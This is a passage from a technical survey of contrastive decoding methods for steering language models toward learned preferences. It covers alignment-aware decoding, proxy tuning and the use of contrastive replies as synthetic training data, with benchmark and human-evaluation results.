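This is the base-plus-contrast form with a steering weight of 1. The formula measures how tuning changes each token's probability in the small model and applies the same change to the large model's predictions. If tuning makes the small model three times as likely to begin with an apology, the formula multiplies the large model's probability of doing so by three before rescaling.

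In the experiments, a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a large untuned model with a small tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over the small tuned one. The combination therefore works best when it draws knowledge from the large model and the manner of answering from the small one.

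*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* introduced proxy tuning, which uses the same arithmetic to adapt models that a developer cannot afford to train or whose weights are private. Proxy tuning needs only output probabilities from the large model, which the paper urges companies to share. Both methods can switch between preferences by swapping small models, but each preference requires its own tuned small model.

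### Contrasting a tuned model with its earlier version

Contrast can also strengthen a preference that a model has already learned. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, start from a flaw in the objective behind DPO. Its optimum, π*, depends on the reference model as well as on the reward, so it can prefer the worse of two replies:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_SFT(y₁)/π_SFT(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

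Here π_SFT, the reference, is the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the earlier example of a dull answer and a good one, perfect training with β = 1 raised the good answer's probability only from 0.1 to 0.45, so greedy decoding would still return the dull one. The ratio of new to old probability is 4.5 for the good answer and 0.61 for the dull one, so choosing the answer with the higher ratio returns the good one.

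Alignment-aware decoding (AAD) applies this to each token. It uses the DPO model as the positive branch and the SFT model as the negative one, discards tokens below a plausibility threshold of 0.1, and picks the remaining token with the highest contrast. This is the subtraction form with γ = 1 and greedy decoding.

A trained pair has a theoretical advantage over a pair of prompts. If DPO reached its exact optimum, and the reward came only at the end of the reply, each token's contrast would be

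[V(text with the token) − V(text before it)]/β

where V is the value function used in guided decoding. The second term is the same for every candidate, so ranking tokens by contrast would rank them by their prospects. Two prompts offer no such guarantee. In practice, DPO learns from limited data, so even a trained pair only approximates this ranking.

They tested AAD on Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and six preference datasets, using only 10% of the training data for DPO. Reward models trained on larger datasets compared its replies with those of the same DPO model under greedy decoding. AAD won between 60% and 99% of comparisons. The results for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters show how the advantage changes when DPO trains all the weights instead of using LoRA:

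| AAD's win rate over greedy DPO | UltraFeedback | Argilla | OpenRLHF | HH-RLHF | Skywork | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA | 86% | 86% | 88% | 61% | 72% | 98% |
| DPO on all weights | 70% | 79% | 73% | 54% | 61% | 89% |

With full training, the advantage shrinks on every dataset. Berdoz and colleagues explain that the model then learns more of the preference, which leaves less for the contrast to recover. AAD still helped on OLMo 2, an open model family whose developers had trained all its weights on a large mixture of preference data. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AAD beat greedy decoding in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter version and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

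People also judged the replies, which is rare in this literature. Forty raters made 502 comparisons of replies generated with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork. They preferred AAD to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time, to the better of two sampled replies 73.5% of the time, and to a form of emulated fine-tuning 70.8% of the time. AAD's win rate against greedy DPO had been 72% when scored by the reward model and 76% when scored by GPT-4. If the raters' comparisons were spread evenly over the four alternatives, 58.7% is only about two standard errors above an even split. The improvement is probably real, but the automatic scores seem to overstate it.

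Several conditions limit the method:

- The two models must match. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the SFT model with a smaller chat model on the negative side, an 8-billion-parameter Llama's reward on Skywork fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or lower, below the 13.6 of greedy DPO.
- The training must have taught the model something. With 1% of the Skywork pairs, AAD won only 51% of comparisons against the better of two samples. With 5% it won 60%, and with all of them 75%.
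- It suits DPO better than PPO. With PPO-trained models, AAD improved the reward on two datasets but lowered it from 7.2 to 3.0 on Skywork. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to the way PPO optimises the model directly against a reward model, which does not preserve the probability gap that AAD relies on.
- It runs at about half the speed of greedy decoding on one graphics processor, and about three quarters of the speed on two.

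### Using contrast to write training data

A developer can avoid the running cost by steering a model once, saving what it writes, and training a model on that text.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tested this for general language modelling. It trained models on a small collection of real text, then generated new text by contrasting the best checkpoint with a weaker one, such as a version saved earlier in training. Models trained on both real and generated text did better than those trained on the real text alone. The contrastive text helped most on tests of reasoning, such as keeping track of objects through a story.

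For preferences, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* used a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO to write lessons for a larger one. The method, ConG, has two stages:

1. Contrast the two versions of the small model to write a reply to each request, and fine-tune the large model on these replies.
2. Sample another reply from the large model, pair it with the contrastive one, and run DPO with the contrastive reply as the preferred one.

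The table averages the scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares replies:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on ordinary replies from the small DPO model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| SFT on contrastive replies (stage 1) | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the best estimate of what contrast adds, because both use supervised training on replies from small models that had learned the same preferences. Training on ordinary replies barely helped, while training on contrastive ones added 10 to 13 points.

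A model can also learn from its own contrast. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 22.8 before training, 37.8 after DPO and 45.5 after ConG. ConG took more training than DPO alone, because creating the contrast required training the model with DPO first.

Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, contrasted chat models with their versions from before any instruction or preference training. Three teachers of 8 to 30 billion parameters answered about 250,000 real user requests, and three smaller or similar-sized students learned from the answers. Averaged over the nine pairs of teacher and student, the students scored as follows:

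| Training replies | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.3 | 56.2% | 42.1% | 73.7 |
| Best of five, chosen by a model | 46.6 | 57.3% | 43.1% | 73.3 |
| Contrastive | 48.9 | 61.3% | 45.5% | 74.5 |

Contrastive replies beat ordinary ones in all nine pairs on WildBench and on AlpacaEval before correcting for length. The gain was smaller after the correction, which suggests that some of the advantage came from longer answers. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 dialogues, ordinary replies did better in four pairs.

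The training requests overlapped with the tests, and included 24% of AlpacaEval's prompts word for word. This cannot explain the difference between the table's rows, since all three sets of replies answered the same requests. It could inflate the datasets' advantage over others, so Ichinose and colleagues removed requests similar to the test prompts and retrained the Llama student. With one of their datasets, the student still scored 52.1 on WildBench, against 39.4 for the best public alternative.

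The benefit did not come from text that looked better. A language model rated the contrastive and ordinary replies about equally. Ichinose and colleagues argue that contrastive replies instead carry a clearer trace of what the teacher learned after pretraining. If post-training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then approximately

contrast of a token ≈ Δθ · ∇ log p(token)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. A high contrast therefore marks tokens that a step along Δθ would encourage. As a check, they trained the original base model on the generated replies and compared the resulting weight change with Δθ. For Olmo 3 7B, the cosine similarity was 0.15 with contrastive replies and 0.13 with ordinary ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. It also means that text can be better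 for training a model without being noticeably better to read.

### Substitutes or complements

In the experiments, steering and training were nearly substitutes when both aimed at the same preference: MCA added little to a model that PPO had already trained well. On Llama-2-7b, where PPO worked well, MCA's gain fell after PPO from 0.35 to 0.10 points on HH-RLHF and from 0.20 to 0.01 on SafeRLHF. PPO had taught Phi-2 little, and MCA added 0.33 points to that model on HH-RLHF both before and after PPO.

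The better a model has learned a preference, the less it gains from steering toward that preference again. Song and colleagues also found that choosing replies by contrast added 9.3 points to the DPO model with the lowest score and 0.6 to the one with the highest. AAD's advantage was likewise smaller after full training.

Steering complements fine-tuning better when it targets preferences that training did not address. For example, general training can teach a model to answer well and decline dangerous requests, while steering by contrast adapts the tone to one user. None of these experiments tests this combination, because each steered toward the same kind of preference that the tuning had targeted.

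A developer can also combine steering with fine-tuning by trying out a preference with a pair of prompts, then training on the steered replies if enough users want it. Berdoz and colleagues tested this kind of training with AAD, using its replies as the preferred responses and ordinary samples from the DPO model as the rejected ones. Under greedy decoding, the best retrained models beat the original DPO model in 62% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 63% on Argilla. After a second round, the win rates fell to 50% and 38%.
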